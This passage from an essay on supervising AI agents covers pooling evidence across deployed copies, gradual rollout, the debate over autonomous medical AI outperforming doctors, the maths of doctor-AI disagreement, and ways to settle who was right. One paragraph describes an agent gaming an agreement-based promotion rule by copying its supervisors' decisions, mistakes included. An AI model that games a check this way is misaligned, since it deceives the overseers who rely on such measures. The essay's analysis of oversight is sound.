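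Having many copies does have an advantage, because the shop can pool evidence from all of them. If ten branches run the same agent version and each checks 300 cases without finding a mistake, each branch alone can put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1%. Together they have 3,000 clean cases and a bound of about 0.1%. A hospital can't do this with ten residents, because knowing that nine are excellent tells it little about the tenth.

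Pooling works only if the branches use the same version and policy and get similar requests. If the case mix differs, they can still pool the evidence for each class of request separately. They can also share failures immediately. If one branch finds a faked photograph that fools the agent, all ten have the same fault, and the other nine can return their agents to drafting before anybody tries it on them.

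The shop also doesn't have to release every copy at once. It could let the new version settle a random 10% of requests, or 20 a day, while the old one handles the rest. If the new version is wrong on 5% of requests, it would then make about seven wrong decisions a week instead of 70. The examiner in *Explain Your Code* was also rolled out gradually. Most students took a graded examination on two exercises, instead of the three that an immediate rollout would have covered, so any fault the staff hadn't yet found could affect fewer grades.

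### When the agent may be better than its supervisor

Entrustment assumes that the supervisor can recognise good work. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla challenge this assumption in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026). They argue that in cognitive medical tasks, AI working alone will probably give better care than doctors, with or without AI. If so, a doctor who checks the AI's work may make it worse.

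They reviewed articles on AI in medicine published since January 2024 and concluded that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skills. They also cite evidence from medicine and other fields that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, it also does better alone than when people work with it. They predict that by 2030 autonomous AI will probably be ready for some real medical work, and maybe a lot of it.

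Pain News Network's *Can AI Outperform Human Doctors?* reports that an AI model outperformed doctors in a test on 76 real emergency patients in Boston, at three stages from arrival to admission. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that in October, after the JAMA article appeared, Microsoft announced a tool that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

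John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects that some of the cited studies are simulations rather than blinded trials, and that others contradict the article's conclusion. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), relaying a Wired article, reports his example, a Nature study that found most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. This is a good objection to the claim about getting information from patients, since an AI can diagnose a well-written case correctly and still fail to find out what is wrong with a frightened patient who leaves things out. Emanuel replied that he and his co-authors were predicting what AI will do in four years. Given the pace of recent progress, that forecast is reasonable, but it is not evidence for removing doctors now.

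Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the article criticises, agrees in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, a skill many doctors had considered distinctly human. He disagrees about the implications, because doctors do more than diagnose and choose treatments, and he expects patients to keep valuing that other work.

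Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Fitt Insider notes that Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, while the American Medical Association represents the doctors whose role is in question. These interests are a reason to look closely at the argument's second step, whose soundness doesn't depend on who makes it.

### What a disagreement shows

Imagine a decision with two options, such as whether to renew a prescription. The AI is right 95% of the time, the doctor 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 14% of cases, and in those cases one of them must be right. The chance that it is the AI is:

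P(AI right, given disagreement) = 0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 68%

So the doctor who overrules the AI is wrong about two times in three. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the doctor would be wrong in 11 of 12 disagreements. The accuracy of the pair depends on how they settle their disagreements.

| Who settles disagreements | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The doctor | 90% |
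| A coin | 92.5% |
| The AI | 95% |
| A reliable independent check | 99.5% |

The first row shows how supervision can make care worse, as Emanuel and colleagues claim. But the last row shows that a less able supervisor can still be very useful, because the doctor disagrees with nine out of ten of the AI's mistakes. When she disagrees, it is therefore much better to have someone review the case again than to reverse the AI's decision straight away.

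Doctors can also do better than the table suggests if they know in which disagreements they are likely to be right. A doctor who has seen the patient limp into the room knows something the AI may not. The case for AI alone is therefore strongest when the doctor and the AI have the same information and the doctor can't tell when she is the one who is wrong. The benefit of involving a doctor also depends on her forming a view before she sees the AI's answer.

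People may be least able to judge an agent on the tasks where it most outperforms them. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, found that people correctly judged relations such as left and right 87.2% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, people scored 71.3% and the model 85.6%, so its lead roughly doubled. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. An employee who easily notices when a refund agent miscounts mugs could still be a bad judge of whether a scratch is longer than the policy allows.

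Promotion rules based on agreement can fail when supervisors are less able than the agent. Suppose a shop promotes its agent when employees, deciding separately, agree with 95% of its decisions. If the employees are right 90% of the time, a perfect agent would agree with them only 90% of the time and never be promoted, while an agent that copied all their decisions, including the mistakes, would reach 100% and be promoted.

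### Settling who was right

Experienced staff carefully worked out the answers to the shop's stored requests, but even experts' answers can be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. When a strong agent disagrees with the shop's answer, somebody should recheck that answer before recording a mistake by the agent. This won't catch mistakes that the agent and the staff both made.

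A panel of experts is better than one supervisor if its members don't know which answer came from the AI. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises a study of AI in virtual urgent care partly because the doctors who judged the answers were not blinded. Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering the consensus of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a typical clinician, as the standard for questions with no single correct answer. Such a standard can show that an AI is as good as the panel, but not that it is better, because the panel will mark the AI wrong if it gives a correct answer that the whole panel misses.

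Some answers are much easier to check than to find. An employee may overlook the serial number in a customer's photograph but can confirm it once the agent points it out. In mathematics, software can check every step of a proof that few people could have written. The shop should ask its agent to support a decision with evidence an employee can check, such as the clause, the tracking record or the part of the photograph it relied on.

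Sometimes a decision can be checked against facts rather than someone's opinion. The shop could ask a random sample of customers to return their stained coats at its expense, then have someone examine the coats. In medicine, a later scan or biopsy may show who was right. But doctors usually see only what happened after the treatment the patient actually received, and a patient can recover despite a bad decision.

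A randomised trial avoids the need to judge each case. A hospital system could randomly assign patients to doctors alone, doctors with AI, or AI alone, and compare how the groups fare. The researchers who tested AI on the 76 emergency patients called for prospective trials in real care. These would need to be large if the differences are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 3.5% to 3.2%, about the gap between patients of doctors with low and high examination scores, a trial would need roughly 56,000 patients in each group. Trials of common, less serious outcomes could be much smaller, and the refund shop could run one on complaints and bank disputes within months.

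Some disagreements are about what to value, and an agent's greater accuracy doesn't settle them. An agent may be right that a shop's policy doesn't cover a regular customer's coat, while the owner wants to refund her anyway. A patient may prefer a treatment that gives him a slightly shorter life with fewer side effects. The owner and the patient are entitled to make those choices even if the agent predicts the results better than they do.
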